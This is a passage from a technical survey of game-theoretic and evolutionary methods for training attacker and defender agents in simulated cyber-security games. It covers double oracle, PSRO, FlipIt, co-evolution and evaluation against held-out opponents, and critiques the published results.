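A generation took about half an hour on one machine with a workstation graphics card, so 100 generations took about two days for each side. Each new blue agent needed at least 113,000 games and each new red agent at least 138,000. The two runs together took at least 25 million games, or 300 million steps, not counting the best responses from step 4. Masukawa and colleagues reported using 250 million steps to train KEEP once for the whole of CAGE 4. McDonald's network has five contested machines, and its games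 are about a fortieth as long as CAGE 4's.

Because opponents are drawn with equal probability, training slows as the pool grows. A red agent that joins the pool at generation 10 supplies about 10% of the next blue agent's games, but one that joins at generation 50 supplies about 2%. If the red agent from generation 100 found a weakness that made blue lose 5 extra points a game, the next blue agent's average training score would fall by only 0.05 points, which could easily be lost in the noise between updates. McDonald expects that in a more complex scenario new agents could stop mattering before the two sides reach an equilibrium, and suggests drawing recent or strong opponents more often. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2, for example, played 80% of its training games against the latest opponent and the rest against earlier ones chosen by quality.

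The thesis reports one run of the procedure for each side, so it can't show how much the results depend on the random seed. It also doesn't compare the agents with any trained against a script such as B-line. The random opponents in the table can't replace that comparison, because both trained blue agents concede the same 0.03 points to a random red agent.

The agents also work only on the network they trained on. A blue agent's input consists of five yes-or-no facts about each of the five machines plus the countdown, and its output has one position for each action on each machine. Adding a sixth machine would change the size of both, so training would have to restart from generation 0.

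## Double oracle: opponent populations built one best response at a time

McDonald's procedure drew training opponents from the pool with equal probability, so a weak early agent appeared as often as a strong recent one. Double oracle, which McMahan, Gordon and Blum introduced in 2003, also builds up a set of policies for each side, but it calculates how often each policy should play by finding an equilibrium of the game restricted to those two sets.

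Each round has four steps:

1. Play every stored red policy against every stored blue policy, and enter the average scores in a payoff table.
2. Solve the table. The solution gives each side a mixture, meaning a probability for each of its stored policies.
3. For each side, find the best response to the other side's mixture. The search covers every possible policy, not only the stored ones.
4. Add any best response that scores better than the current mixture, and start the next round. If neither side has one, stop.

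The "oracles" in the name are the two procedures that supply the best responses in step 3, one for red and one for blue.

### The algorithm on the invented game

In the invented game of escalating and restoring, suppose red starts with only "escalate" and blue with only "wait".

| Round | Red's set | Blue's set | Equilibrium of the sets | Red's points | Added next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Escalate | Wait | Escalate against wait | 2 | Blue: restore |
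| 2 | Escalate | Wait, restore | Escalate against restore | 1 | Red: exploit again |
| 3 | Escalate, exploit again | Wait, restore | Red escalates 2/3 of the time, blue waits 1/3 | 4/3 | Nothing |

In round 1, escalating is already red's best response to a blue agent that waits, but blue can cut its loss from 2 points to 1 by restoring. In round 2, blue always restores in the solution, so red gains by exploiting the server again. In round 3, neither side can improve on its mixture, and the algorithm stops at the equilibrium of the whole game.

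Step 3 also shows how far the algorithm still has to go. Let $\beta_t$ and $\rho_t$ be the mixtures in round $t$, and let $u$ be red's points. The value of the full game then lies between the two best-response scores:

$$\min_\beta u(\beta,\rho_t) \;\le\; \text{value} \;\le\; \max_\rho u(\beta_t,\rho).$$

The distance between the two ends is the sum of the two mixtures' exploitabilities. The ends are 1 and 2 in both of the first two rounds, and they meet at 4/3 in round 3. Blue's policy in round 2 loses as much to a best response as its policy in round 1, so stopping early can return a defender that is no safer than the one the run began with.

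Here the algorithm had to collect every strategy before it stopped. It saves work only in larger games whose equilibria use a small fraction of the available policies.

Lanctot and colleagues published the general version, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), in 2017. It uses deep reinforcement learning for step 3 and lets the designer choose how to weight the stored policies in step 2. Equal weights give a form of fictitious play similar to McDonald's version. Putting all the weight on the newest policy gives repeated best responses, which cycle in the invented game. Equilibrium weights give double oracle.

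### When the best responses are only approximate

Double oracle is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium when the number of policies is finite and the best responses are exact. Eghtesad, Vorobeychik and Laszka (2019) point out in *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Moving Target Defense* that this guarantee no longer holds when a neural network learns the responses.

When best responses are learned, the algorithm stops once neither training run finds an improvement, even if one exists. In the invented game, if red's learner fails to discover "exploit again" in round 2, the algorithm stops and returns a blue agent that always restores. It reports that red earns 1 point, although a competent red agent would earn 2. The error wouldn't show up in the payoff table, because the missing strategy isn't in it.

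The payoffs in the table are also estimates, averaged over simulated games. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik, 2026) starts from a known bound. If no entry is wrong by more than τ, neither side can gain more than 2τ by switching to another policy in the table. KEEP's average over 100 episodes in CAGE 4 had a standard error of about 6.3 points against the stock attacker. Errors of that size would allow a gain of about 13 points, and the largest error in a big table will usually be worse than a typical one. The bound doesn't cover policies outside the table.

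Double oracle is also harder to use when the game is not zero-sum. All equilibria of a zero-sum game have the same value, and linear programming finds one quickly. Other games can have several equilibria with different payoffs, and which one double oracle reaches may depend on its starting policies. Nobody knows an efficient exact method for such games in general, so Eghtesad and colleagues used an approximate solver.

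### Resetting servers before an attacker takes them

*Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (Tong, Laszka, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2019) used double oracle to decide which alerts from an intrusion-detection system a defender should investigate first. Eghtesad and colleagues then applied it to moving target defence, in which a defender keeps changing its systems so that what an attacker has learned about them goes out of date.

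Their game, based on a model by Prakash and Wellman, has ten servers and lasts 1,000 steps. At each step, red can probe one server, and blue can reimage one. If red has probed a server $\rho$ times since its last reimaging, the next probe takes control of it with probability

$$1 - e^{-0.05(\rho+1)}.$$

The first probe succeeds about 5% of the time, and each failure raises the next one's chance of success. The chance that a server survives $k$ probes is the product of their failure probabilities, $e^{-0.05\,k(k+1)/2}$, which is 47% after five probes and 6% after ten. Reimaging resets the probe count to zero and returns the server to blue's control, but takes it offline for seven steps. If blue reimaged a different server at every step, seven of the ten would always be down.

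Red knows which servers it controls, but blue does not. If red has rarely probed a server, blue can't tell whether the server is safe or whether red already controls it and has no need to probe it again. Eghtesad and colleagues therefore added two numbers per server to blue's observation, the time since the last probe blue noticed and the time since the last reimaging. These replace a long history that would have made the learning problem much larger.

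Blue's reward at each step depends on the share of servers that are online and under its control. With a discount factor of 0.99, a blue agent that always kept all ten servers online and under its control would score 98.20, and one that never had any in that state would score 26.89. In the main version, red is rewarded for servers that are offline as well as for those it controls, and loses 0.2 for each probe. The game is not zero-sum, and even a red agent that does nothing scores 26.89.

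#### Number of training runs

The sets started with four red and five blue hand-written policies, including one on each side that did nothing. Of the other three red policies, one probed a random server, one probed the server with the most probes so far, and one did the same as the second but only while red held fewer than half the servers. The blue policies included one that reimaged a random server every four steps.

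Each best response came from a new neural network trained with deep Q-learning for 500 episodes, which took about 1.5 hours. Eghtesad and colleagues say both that the algorithm converged in six iterations and that it took about four training runs per side. Their graph counts each training run as an iteration, so the total was between six and eight runs. They report a total time of six hours, which covers only four runs. Since each run depends on the result of the one before, eight runs would take about 12 hours.

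#### Scores against the scripts

The table shows blue's score against the scripted attackers. The best rule is the hand-written one that did best against all four of them.

| Blue policy | Idle red | Most-probed server | Random server | Stops at half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never reimages | 98.20 | 47.69 | 46.74 | 85.98 |
| Reimages a random server | 95.83 | 67.12 | 76.23 | 81.32 |
| Best hand-written rule | 98.20 | 93.01 | 89.48 | 88.81 |
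| Double-oracle mixture | 97.47 | 87.84 | 88.16 | 87.91 |

The learned mixture does far better than doing nothing or reimaging at random, and it scores almost the same against all three active attackers. But it scores below the best hand-written rule in every column, by between 0.7 and 5.2 points. The invented game showed that this is to be expected. The mixture's advantage should appear against an attacker that adapts, but Eghtesad and colleagues report no attacker trained specifically against the best hand-written rule, so the comparison that would justify the extra work is missing.

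All four of these scripts were in the red set from the start, and double oracle trained its first defender against a mixture of them, so none is a held-out opponent.

The algorithm's last two training runs do provide a kind of dedicated-opponent test, because it stops only after training a new agent against each side's final mixture and finding no improvement. As in McDonald's test, the new agents may share the pool's blind spots.

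Eghtesad and colleagues also started the algorithm with only the two policies that do nothing. Over three such runs, red's equilibrium score was 46.34 to 50.72 and blue's was 88.92 to 90.23. Three runs that started with the scripts gave 46.46 to 49.13 for red and 87.27 to 88.69 for blue. Training therefore produced opponents of about the same strength without any expert knowledge, and the choice of equilibrium made little difference in this game. The defenders from the do-nothing runs had never trained against the scripts, so playing them against the scripts would have been a true held-out test, but the paper reports only their scores against their own opponents.

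Each side's payoffs mattered more than the starting policies. When offline servers didn't affect either side's payoff, red scored 26.89 and blue 98.20 in all four settings tested, the same as if red never attacked. When offline servers raised red's payoff without lowering blue's, both sides did well, with red scoring between 65 and 79 and blue about 98. Learned opponents can thus look weak or strong because of the payoffs the designers chose.

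### FlipIt: a pool that stays the same

*PoolFlip* (Cadet, Boboila and colleagues, 2025) tests trained defenders against held-out attackers. Its environment extends FlipIt, a game that van Dijk, Juels, Oprea and Rivest designed to model attackers who take over a system unnoticed. Red and blue compete for a single resource, such as a password or a server. At each step, each side can flip the resource (try to take control), check who controls it, or sleep. Each side learns of the other's flips only when it flips or checks.

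An episode lasts 100 steps, and blue starts with the resource. Each step of control earns 1 point, a flip costs 2 and a check costs 1. If both sides flip at once, the one that already had control keeps it. Suppose red flips every $n$ steps. A blue agent that knew the timing could flip at the same moments and never lose control. It would score about

$$100 - \frac{200}{n},$$

or 50 points if red flips every four steps, 67 if every six, and 75 if every eight. The less often red flips, the easier it is to beat.

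#### Training and the unfamiliar attackers

Cadet and colleagues call their method Flip-PSRO. The main experiments used a pool of five attacker scripts: one that flips every four steps, one that flips in bursts of three, one whose chance of flipping grows with time, and two that check periodically and flip if they have lost control. Blue trained with PPO for 200 iterations of 100 episodes. After each iteration, Cadet and colleagues measured blue's results against every script, and one version of the method then assigned more of the next games to the harder scripts. In the best version, a script counted as hard if blue often controlled the resource for less than half of an episode.

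This tests whether a defender benefits from training on a weighted mixture of scripts, a setup closer to Tuned PPO in CAGE 2 than to a population of learned opponents. Despite the name, it isn't the full double-oracle loop, because no new red policy joined the pool and no one solved for an equilibrium between the two sides.

The comparison method, iterated best response, trained blue on the five scripts one after another. For the held-out test, Cadet and colleagues made seven new attackers by changing the timing of four of the scripts. The table shows blue's average scores.

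| How blue trained | Five training scripts | Seven new variants | Red flips every 4 steps (trained) | Red flips every 6 steps (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One script after another | 23.2 | 14.2 | 21.9 | −10.4 |
| All scripts, equal shares | 25.8 | 27.2 | 11.1 | 14.8 |
| More games against hard scripts, 50% control target | 31.1 | 32.3 | 36.8 | 29.6 |
| More games against hard scripts, 70% control target | 27.4 | 20.1 | 43.5 | 4.2 |

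Cadet and colleagues report twice the score against an attack that was not in training, with the held-out average rising from 14.2 to 32.3. Most of that gain, 13.0 of the 18.1 points, comes from training on all the scripts at once in equal shares. The choice of weights can also lower the score, since the 70% target did worse on the new variants than equal shares did.

The last two columns give the clearest sign of overfitting. An attacker that flips every six steps is easier to beat than one that flips every four, so a general defender should do better against it. The defender with the 70% target came close to the maximum of 50 against the familiar attacker, but scored only 4.2 against the slower one, where about 67 was possible. The defender trained on one script after another lost points overall. As in King and colleagues' test with half-asleep attackers, the new opponent's difficulty can't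 explain the loss. These defenders had learned the timing of the attackers they trained against, and Cadet and colleagues note that they transferred best when the new interval was a multiple of the training interval.

The average over the seven variants hides some of this, because several of them attack less often than the originals, which makes them easier. The hardest was probably the script with bursts of six flips instead of three. The best defender scored 4.2 against it, and the other three scored below zero. Cadet and colleagues give no spread for the held-out scores. Because the variants come from the same families as the training scripts, the results are little evidence of how a defender would do against an attacker with a different kind of strategy, let alone one trained to beat it.

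Training on the scripts in sequence also led to forgetting. Against the last script, which checks often and flips as soon as it has lost control, the defender scored 23.5, about the same as a specialist trained on that script alone (23.7). Against the burst script, which came second in the sequence, it scored only 9.2, while that script's specialist scored 42.0. The specialists averaged 40.0 against their own scripts, and the gap between that and a general defender's average roughly indicates how much the general defender loses by not knowing which attacker it faces.

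#### Letting the pool grow

In a separate experiment, Cadet and colleagues added earlier versions of the trained agent to the pool, as Hammar and Stadler did in their 2020 game. The agent can play either side because the rules are the same for both. They cite MACTA (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which trained a population of agents to carry out and detect cache timing attacks, in which one program infers another's secrets from how quickly memory responds.

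In this experiment, the agent's scores against the scripts fell as it trained to beat its past versions. Cadet and colleagues had cut the penalty for a check to 0.1 for these runs, which made checking often and flipping after losing control an obviously good strategy. Two copies that had learned this reached a stalemate. Cadet and colleagues expect self-play to help more in games with more actions. They didn't train an opponent specifically to beat either kind of defender, so it is unclear whether the agent gave up points against the scripts to become harder to exploit or simply got worse.

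### Several learners for each side

A learned best response is only as good as the method that learns it. *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of Autonomous Cyber-Defence Agents* (Palmer, Swaby and colleagues, 2025) extends double oracle with multiple response oracles, which let the side looking for a best response use several learning methods. The payoff table then includes policies from all of them.

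With this change, testing a frozen defender against several trained attackers gives a tighter bound on how badly it can lose. This is valuable because the best learning method depends on the simulator, as the results with Trident showed. Palmer and colleagues also present the extended method as a way to evaluate the growing number of published defenders together. In such an evaluation, a defender receives weight in the equilibrium only if it contributes something against the attackers found so far, regardless of its average score against one script.

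#### Speeding up each best response

More learners also mean more training, and Palmer and colleagues describe double oracle as already computationally expensive for cyber agents. They therefore add potential-based reward shaping, which gives a learning agent hints about its progress without changing which policy is best. The designer picks a function $\Phi(s)$ that says how promising a state is. For red, it could rise as red gets closer to an important server. The agent then receives the shaped reward

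$$r'_{t+1} = r_{t+1} + \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t).$$

When the discounted rewards of an episode are added up, each $\Phi$ cancels with the one in the next step, apart from the first and the last. If $\Phi$ is zero at the end of the episode, the return becomes

$$G'_0 = G_0 - \Phi(s_0).$$

Every policy loses the same constant, so their ranking doesn't change. This matters more in double oracle than in ordinary training, because an arbitrary bonus, such as Trident's reward for milestones, can make the agent learn something other than a best response, which makes both the payoff table and the stopping rule unreliable. Shaping could help most in games like McDonald's, where red often earns nothing until it has taken several correct actions in a row.

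#### Measured exploitability

Miles (2024), a co-author of the paper, published figures for what appears to be the same method in the conference poster *AI vs. AI*. The poster describes a BAE Systems framework that uses multiple response oracles and returns an ensemble of defenders, with weights taken from the equilibrium. It argues that military defenders will probably run in places where nobody can retrain them, against attackers with the resources to invent new methods, so the frozen ensemble has to withstand new attacks as it is.

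Miles measures exploitability as the points red gains by switching from its current policies to a newly trained best response. This test against a dedicated opponent is stricter than the tests against scripts that Eghtesad and colleagues and Cadet and colleagues report.

| Simulator | How red learned | Exploitability at the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAGE Challenge 2 | PPO | 39.52 | −12.50 |
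| PrimAITE | Genetic algorithm | 0.01938 | 0.0036 |

PrimAITE is another cyber-defence simulator. A genetic algorithm improves a group of candidate policies by selecting and varying the best ones. The fall in PrimAITE is 81%, but the poster doesn't give the scale of the scores, so it is hard to say how much damage either figure represents.

In CAGE 2, the newly trained attacker's gain was −12.50, meaning it did 12.5 points worse than the mixture it was supposed to improve on. The poster calls this a reduction of 132% and concludes that red was unable to win. However, red could always gain zero by keeping its current policies, so PPO fell at least 12.5 points short of a best response. The real exploitability is zero or higher, and how much higher can't be determined from this experiment.

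The result is still encouraging, since the same kind of training produced a gain of 39.52 points at the start and none at the end. The defender may have become harder to attack, or the attacker may have trained badly, as Trident's PPO attacker probably did against HMARL4. Repeating the last training run with several random seeds, or with the other learners the method allows, would help distinguish these explanations.

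The starting defender's 39.52 is also hard to compare with CAGE 2 competition scores. The leading entries lost between 11 and 20 points per 100 steps against B-line and Meander, so losing an extra 40 over 100 steps would be a large loss. But the poster doesn't include the episode length or how the first blue agent was trained.

### What a population costs

Most of the bill depends on two numbers. Let $T$ be the number of episodes it takes to train one best response and $k$ the number of episodes needed to measure one pair of policies. If each side ends up with $n$ trained policies, then

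$$\text{training} = 2nT, \qquad \text{measuring} = n^2 k.$$

The compute needed for training grows in proportion to the number of policies, while the compute needed for measuring grows with the square of that number. The two amounts are equal when $n = 2T/k$.

Training limits the use of double oracle in large simulators. McDonald's agents needed at least 113,000 training games each and played 50 games per pair in the pool test, so playing every pair would take as many games as training only at about 5,000 policies per side. With KEEP's 500,000 training episodes and 100 episodes per pair, the figure is 10,000 policies per side. If double oracle needed eight best responses, as it may have in the server game, and each took as much training as KEEP, the total would be 2 billion simulator steps. McDonald's two runs of fictitious play used about 300 million. The amount of training required may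 be why the published double-oracle results come from smaller problems than CAGE 4.

When training runs are short, evaluating the policies against each other can take almost as many episodes as training them. Eghtesad and colleagues used only 500 episodes per training run. If each pair of policies had been evaluated for 50 episodes, filling their final table of about eight red and nine blue policies would have taken 3,600 episodes, compared with 4,000 for eight training runs. Faster simulators shorten both training and evaluation, but Lanier and colleagues note that they usually do so by leaving out details about hosts and processes that the analysis may need.

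#### Large action sets

Each training run also gets harder as the network grows, because every device adds its own actions. *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games*, by Lanier and Vorobeychik, addresses this problem using CyGym, a simulator built around a two-player, non-zero-sum game. Its method, MetaDOAR, adds a controller to double oracle that learns to score the devices and pick a small subset. An ordinary agent then searches for a good action only on those devices. Each best response takes less compute this way, but if the controller never selects the device where a weakness lies, the search will miss it and the algorithm may stop too soon.

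#### Measuring fewer pairs

Lanier and colleagues reduce the other cost, the payoff table. Their method rests on the observation that most entries have little influence on the result. An error in the score of a pair can matter only if the equilibrium uses at least one of the two policies. With $n_D$ blue and $n_A$ red policies, of which the equilibrium uses $s_D$ and $s_A$, the number of pairs to measure is

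$$n_D s_A + n_A s_D - s_D s_A.$$

Confirming an equilibrium requires evaluating only the pairs that include at least one of the policies it uses. In a game with 21 policies on each side and an equilibrium that uses two of each, that is 80 of the 441 pairs. In another game of the same size, the equilibrium uses 12 of each, so 360 pairs are needed and few can be skipped. But nobody knows in advance which policies the equilibrium uses.

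Their procedure therefore guesses and corrects itself:

1. A group of small neural networks, trained on every pair measured so far, predicts the scores of the rest.
2. The procedure solves many randomly varied versions of the table and records how much weight each policy gets on average.
3. It simulates the pair whose two policies carry the most weight and whose predicted score is most uncertain.
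4. Occasionally it simulates a random pair instead, because two policies can look alike to the networks and still perform very differently.

The tests used artificial games in which the correct answer could be calculated. The sets grew from three to 14 policies per side over 12 rounds. The table gives the final exploitability as a fraction of the payoff range. Exploitability here is the larger of the two players' possible gains, rather than their average or sum, the other two conventions. In the game Colonel Blotto, two sides divide soldiers among several battlefields.

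| How the payoff table was filled | Episodes | First game | Colonel Blotto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen and predicted by the new method | 256 | 0.024 | 0.082 |
| Random pairs, one flat value for the rest | 256 | 0.113 | 0.293 |
| Every pair simulated | 784 | 0.036 | 0.045 |

With a third of the episodes, the new method did about as well as the complete table in the first game, and its small advantage was not statistically significant. The complete table was clearly better in Colonel Blotto, whose equilibrium uses many strategies. About 62% of the new method's gain over random measurement came from predicting the missing scores, and the rest came from choosing which pairs to simulate.

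On CyGym and on a new game in which the machines are language-model agents that red can mislead with hidden instructions, the method reached the lowest exploitability after simulating one pair, although both tests started from a table that was already mostly full. In CyberWheel, there was no difference between the methods that simulated any pairs. The savings apply only to simulating pairs, and Lanier and colleagues count training episodes separately. For the two new cyber games, they measured exploitability within a fixed set of stored policies and trained no new attacker against the result. The method can find the equilibrium of a given population with few simulations, but it cannot find an attack that the population lacks, such as "exploit again" in the invented game when red's learner missed it.

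## Evolving attackers and defenders together

Double oracle adds one trained policy at a time, while evolutionary algorithms change a whole population at once. They score every candidate, keep the better ones, and make new candidates by combining and randomly altering those. This requires no gradient, so a candidate can be a table of probabilities or a short program as well as a neural network.

### Attackers evolved against a fixed defence

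The simplest version evolves only one side. *Adaptive Attacker Strategy Development Against Moving Target Cyber Defenses* (Winterrose, Carter and colleagues, 2014) evolved attackers against a defence that keeps switching a computer between operating systems. Blue has five systems, four Linux distributions and FreeBSD, and runs one of them in each round. Red works each round on an exploit for a system of its choice. An exploit takes about 25 rounds of work, though red doesn't know the exact number in advance. A finished exploit always works on its target, and it works on another system with a probability equal to the similarity of the two systems' code, which is 59–87% between two Linux systems but less than 4% between FreeBSD and any of them. Red scores only from the third successful round in a row.

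Blue followed one of two fixed schedules. The first picked the next system at random but never used the same one twice in a row. The second rotated through Fedora, Debian and FreeBSD, so that successive systems differed as much as possible. Red's population of 30 finite-state machines evolved for 100 generations.

Within a few generations, the attackers developed opposite habits. Against the rotation they put most of their effort into the FreeBSD exploit, and against the random schedule they avoided it. Any three rounds of the rotation include FreeBSD, so red can rarely score without that exploit. Under the random schedule, the probability that three rounds in a row all avoid FreeBSD is

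$$\frac{4}{5}\times\frac{3}{4}\times\frac{3}{4} = 0.45,$$

so red can often score with Linux exploits alone.

The better defence depended on the length of the game. Red scored much less against the rotation than against the other schedule in 75-round games, about the same in 100-round games, and more in 125-round games. Red needs three exploits, which take about 75 rounds, to beat the rotation completely, so it runs out of time in the shortest games.

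The evolved attackers are dedicated opponents, like those Trident trained twelve years later. They show how well a schedule performs against an attacker that has time to study it. Winterrose and colleagues left it to future work to make the defender adapt in return.

### Two populations that select each other

Competitive co-evolution evolves both sides. O'Reilly, Toutouh and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Genetic Programming for Cyber Security*, describe a version in which the sides take turns:

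1. Create a random population of attackers and another of defenders.
2. Select good attackers, combine them and mutate the results.
3. Play the new attackers against the current defenders, and turn each attacker's results into one number, its fitness.
4. If the best new attacker is fitter than the worst old one, replace the old one.
5. Do the same for the defenders against the updated attackers, then return to step 2.

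Fitness is often an average. If $u(\rho_i,\beta_j)$ is the number of points attacker $i$ scores against defender $j$, and each population has $N$ members, then

$$F(\rho_i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} u(\rho_i,\beta_j), \qquad F(\beta_j) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} u(\rho_i,\beta_j).$$

Using each candidate's worst result as its fitness would favour caution. With $N$ attackers and $N$ defenders, playing every pair takes $N^2$ matches. Giving each candidate a single match takes only $N$, but its fitness then depends heavily on which opponent it happened to meet.

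The matches fill the same kind of payoff table as in double oracle, but every current opponent counts equally, and opponents that have died out no longer count.

O'Reilly and colleagues apply the method to a network divided into sealed-off segments. Defenders choose where to put the devices a mission needs and how sensitive to make the monitoring. Attackers choose the strength, duration and number of malware attacks. A simulation of the malware's spread calculates how long the attacks delay the mission, and that delay determines both sides' fitness. The search found damaging attack patterns that nobody had identified beforehand.

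### Gradient-based and evolutionary training compared

Shashkov, Hemberg and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial agent-learning for cybersecurity*, trained attackers and defenders together with several algorithms, then played agents from different runs against each other. The gradient-based method was A2C, which Kunz and colleagues also used. Three evolutionary methods varied the weights of similar neural networks at random:

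- (1+1)-ES tries one variation at a time and adopts it if it does better.
- FB-ES also tries one, but moves only part of the way towards it.
- CEM plays eight variations of each side against each other and moves to a weighted average of the best four.

Some agents also trained with a tree search modelled on the game-playing program AlphaZero, updating their networks with either gradients (AZ) or evolution (AZ-ES).

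In the board game Connect 4, the player trained with (1+1)-ES did best, winning 61% of its games when it moved first. When all players could search ahead during play, AZ-ES did best, winning 78%.

The second environment, SNAPT, is a small intrusion game on three devices. Red tries to compromise devices. Blue, which does not know where red is, either makes devices harder to exploit or tries to detect a recent break-in. AZ-ES trained the best attacker, which won 68% of its games, followed by A2C's attacker with 62.5%. The evolutionary methods without tree search trained the best defenders. CEM's defender lost 17% of its games, and (1+1)-ES's lost 23%.

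The third was a six-node version of CyberBattleSim in which blue can reimage a node at fixed intervals. Each algorithm trained for 24 hours. The table gives red's average score against all the defenders, the average score blue conceded to all the attackers, and the most blue conceded to any one attacker.

| Training method | Red's average score | Blue conceded on average | Blue conceded at worst |
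|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 349 | 296 | 422 |
| FB-ES | 323 | 205 | 277 |
| CEM | 293 | 216 | 304 |
| (1+1)-ES | 98 | 300 | 414 |
| A2C alternating with FB-ES | 345 | 189 | 255 |
| A2C alternating with CEM | 340 | 233 | 322 |
| None (random actions) | 38 | 279 | 386 |

Gradient-based training produced the best attacker, but FB-ES and CEM produced much better defenders than A2C did. A2C's defender did worse than one that acted at random. The attacker it trained with scored 422 points against it and 467 in an undefended network.

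The alternating methods follow each evolutionary update with a gradient update, and both sides keep learning. Combining A2C with FB-ES produced the best defender and an attacker almost as good as A2C's. No other defender conceded less to any of the seven attackers. Shashkov and colleagues suggest that A2C alone defended badly because the changing attacker made its learning problem unstable.

These defenders could not react to red because they observed only the time, how often they had reimaged each node and whether the node was running. They therefore learned schedules, like the ones Winterrose and colleagues wrote by hand. The results may not carry over to a defender that receives alerts.

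Shashkov and colleagues trained each method only once and were reluctant to claim the differences were statistically significant. They write in the abstract that the combined method does best when both sides train together rather than against opponents that don't learn, but the main results can't support that comparison because they include no run in which one side trained alone.

### How co-evolution fails

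O'Reilly and colleagues list four common failures. They give no security example of any of them, but the SNAPT results come close to two.

Disengagement happens when one side gets so far ahead that neither can learn from the matches. If every defender loses every game, they all have the same fitness, so selection cannot favor the better ones. In SNAPT, A2C's attacker won 94 of 100 games against the defender it had trained with, and AZ-ES's attacker won all 100, while CEM's attacker won only 12.

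Overspecialisation means learning to beat some opponents at the expense of others. AZ-ES's defender lost 6 to 14 games in 100 to the three weakest attackers, while a random defender lost 37 to 47. But it lost every game to the attacker it had trained with, while the random defender lost 49 in 100. Each method had only one training run, so it is unclear whether training or chance caused this.

Cycling is a return to old strategies, which McDonald observed at the server. Forgetting is the loss of a skill after the opponents that required it have died out. The nearest security example of forgetting comes from training against scripted attackers, where Cadet and colleagues' defender lost most of its skill against one attacker while training against the next ones.

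A common remedy for forgetting is to keep an archive of past opponents, much like an opponent pool. In *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, Simione and Nolfi (2019) distinguish progress against current opponents, against past ones, and against all opponents, including new ones. An archive ensures progress only against past opponents, and agents can overfit to it. In an earlier predator-prey experiment, robots evolved against a full archive were less effective than robots evolved without one.

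Simione and Nolfi evolved the same kind of robots with a different safeguard. Their method evolves one side against 10 of its 80 opponents for 100 generations, then ranks the old and new candidates by their results against all 80. The method drops candidates that improved only against the chosen ten. Over 150,000 generations, plain co-evolution produced no lasting progress against past or future opponents. With the safeguard, predators kept improving against the final generation of prey until about generation 80,000, and prey kept improving against the final predators until about generation 120,000.

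### Evolving one side or both in CAGE 4

In *Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics*, Hemberg, Liu and colleagues (2025) made the comparison missing from the 2023 study. They changed CAGE 4 so that red could learn too, and wrote a scripted blue team for red to train against. They evolved blue alone against the stock attacker, red alone against the scripted defender, and both sides together.

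An agent's policy took one of two forms. The first was a table like the stock attacker's, with a row for each state and a column for each action, and evolution set the probabilities. The second was a short Python program made of "if" rules, which evolution assembled from the conditions, actions and targets listed in a grammar. In one variant, a language model rewrote the programs, replacing random mutation.

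Within these two forms, they varied several design choices:

- **Probabilities.** Limiting each entry in the table to four possible values before rescaling worked better for red than allowing any value.
- **Controllers.** Giving each team member its own controller helped when the controllers were tables, but made little difference when they were programs.
- **Observations.** Programs that could use more facts about the network scored higher, although the search space was larger.
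- **Targets.** Always attacking the most recently discovered machine may have helped red slightly.
- **Language model.** GPT-3.5 produced valid programs 92% of the time, but red scored lower than with random mutation.

Red's programs scored about ten times as much as its tables.

For both representations, each side reached higher scores and held them longer when it evolved alone. When both sides evolved, their scores fluctuated, with less extreme highs and lows, and showed signs of oscillation, which may be a cycle. Hemberg and colleagues present these results mostly as curves.

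Blue's peak score is weak evidence that evolution improved the defenders, because the best randomly generated blue team already scored zero, the maximum, before any selection. By comparison, KEEP loses about 190 points in a full 500-step episode, or nearly 30 per 75 steps on average. Hemberg and colleagues used episodes of only 75 steps, in which the stock attacker probably doesn't get far. They also scored each pairing on just two episodes and picked the best of ten teams, which favours lucky ones.

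### Why a higher peak is not robustness

The lower scores under co-evolution are what theory predicts. Let $\sigma_R$ be the scripted attacker, $\sigma_B$ the scripted defender, and $v$ blue's return, as before. In a zero-sum game,

$$\max_\beta v(\beta,\sigma_R) \;\ge\; v^* \;\ge\; \min_\rho v(\sigma_B,\rho).$$

The left side is the best blue can do against a script, and the right side is blue's return when red has learned to beat the scripted defender. Each player therefore does at least as well against a fixed opponent as at equilibrium, if it trains well. In the invented game, for example, blue lost less to the script that always escalates than it does at equilibrium.

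A higher peak measures how well an agent exploits its scripted opponent. The drop under co-evolution doesn't prove that co-evolved agents are more robust. They may have trained badly, since each population had only ten members and some runs may have lasted only about 20 generations.

This can't be determined from the curves, for the same reason that a steady win rate between training partners was weak evidence of skill in self-play. Simione and Nolfi's final predators scored about 0.25 against prey of their own generation but about 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000. The predators' fitness had fallen during evolution because the prey had improved more.

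### Tests that would measure robustness

Hemberg and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test their agents on opponents from outside the training run. A fair comparison would freeze the agents evolved alone and those evolved together, then play both against the same held-out opponents. Simione and Nolfi take such opponents from other runs of the same experiment. O'Reilly and colleagues store agents from many runs, play every attacker against every defender, and rank them by several criteria. In one of their examples, the attacker with the best combined score was not the one with the best worst-case result.

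Ranking strategies by their number of wins can mislead, even in a large tournament. *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification* (2011) gives the example of a strategy that beats 499 of 500 opponents and ranks above one that beats 498, although the second wins when the two meet. The paper describes a remedy called the dominance tournament, which looks for a sequence of champions that each beat all the previous ones.

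The decisive test of robustness is still to run each frozen agent against an opponent optimized specifically against it. The result is exact if the game is small enough to compute the best response.

Goel, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolutionary Defence of Active Directory Attack Graphs via GNN-Approximated Dynamic Programming*, did this for Active Directory, the system that manages accounts and permissions in most large Windows networks. Blue removes five links from the network in advance. Red knows which ones and tries to reach an administrator's account. Each link it tries may work, fail or lead to its detection, which ends the attack. Red's best chance of success from state $s$ is

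$$f(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} \Pr(s' \mid s,a)\, f(s').$$

A neural network learns to estimate this chance, and an evolutionary search uses the estimates to find better sets of links to remove. Those sets then become new training examples for the network. The attacker is a single model that learns to solve red's problem, rather than an evolving population.

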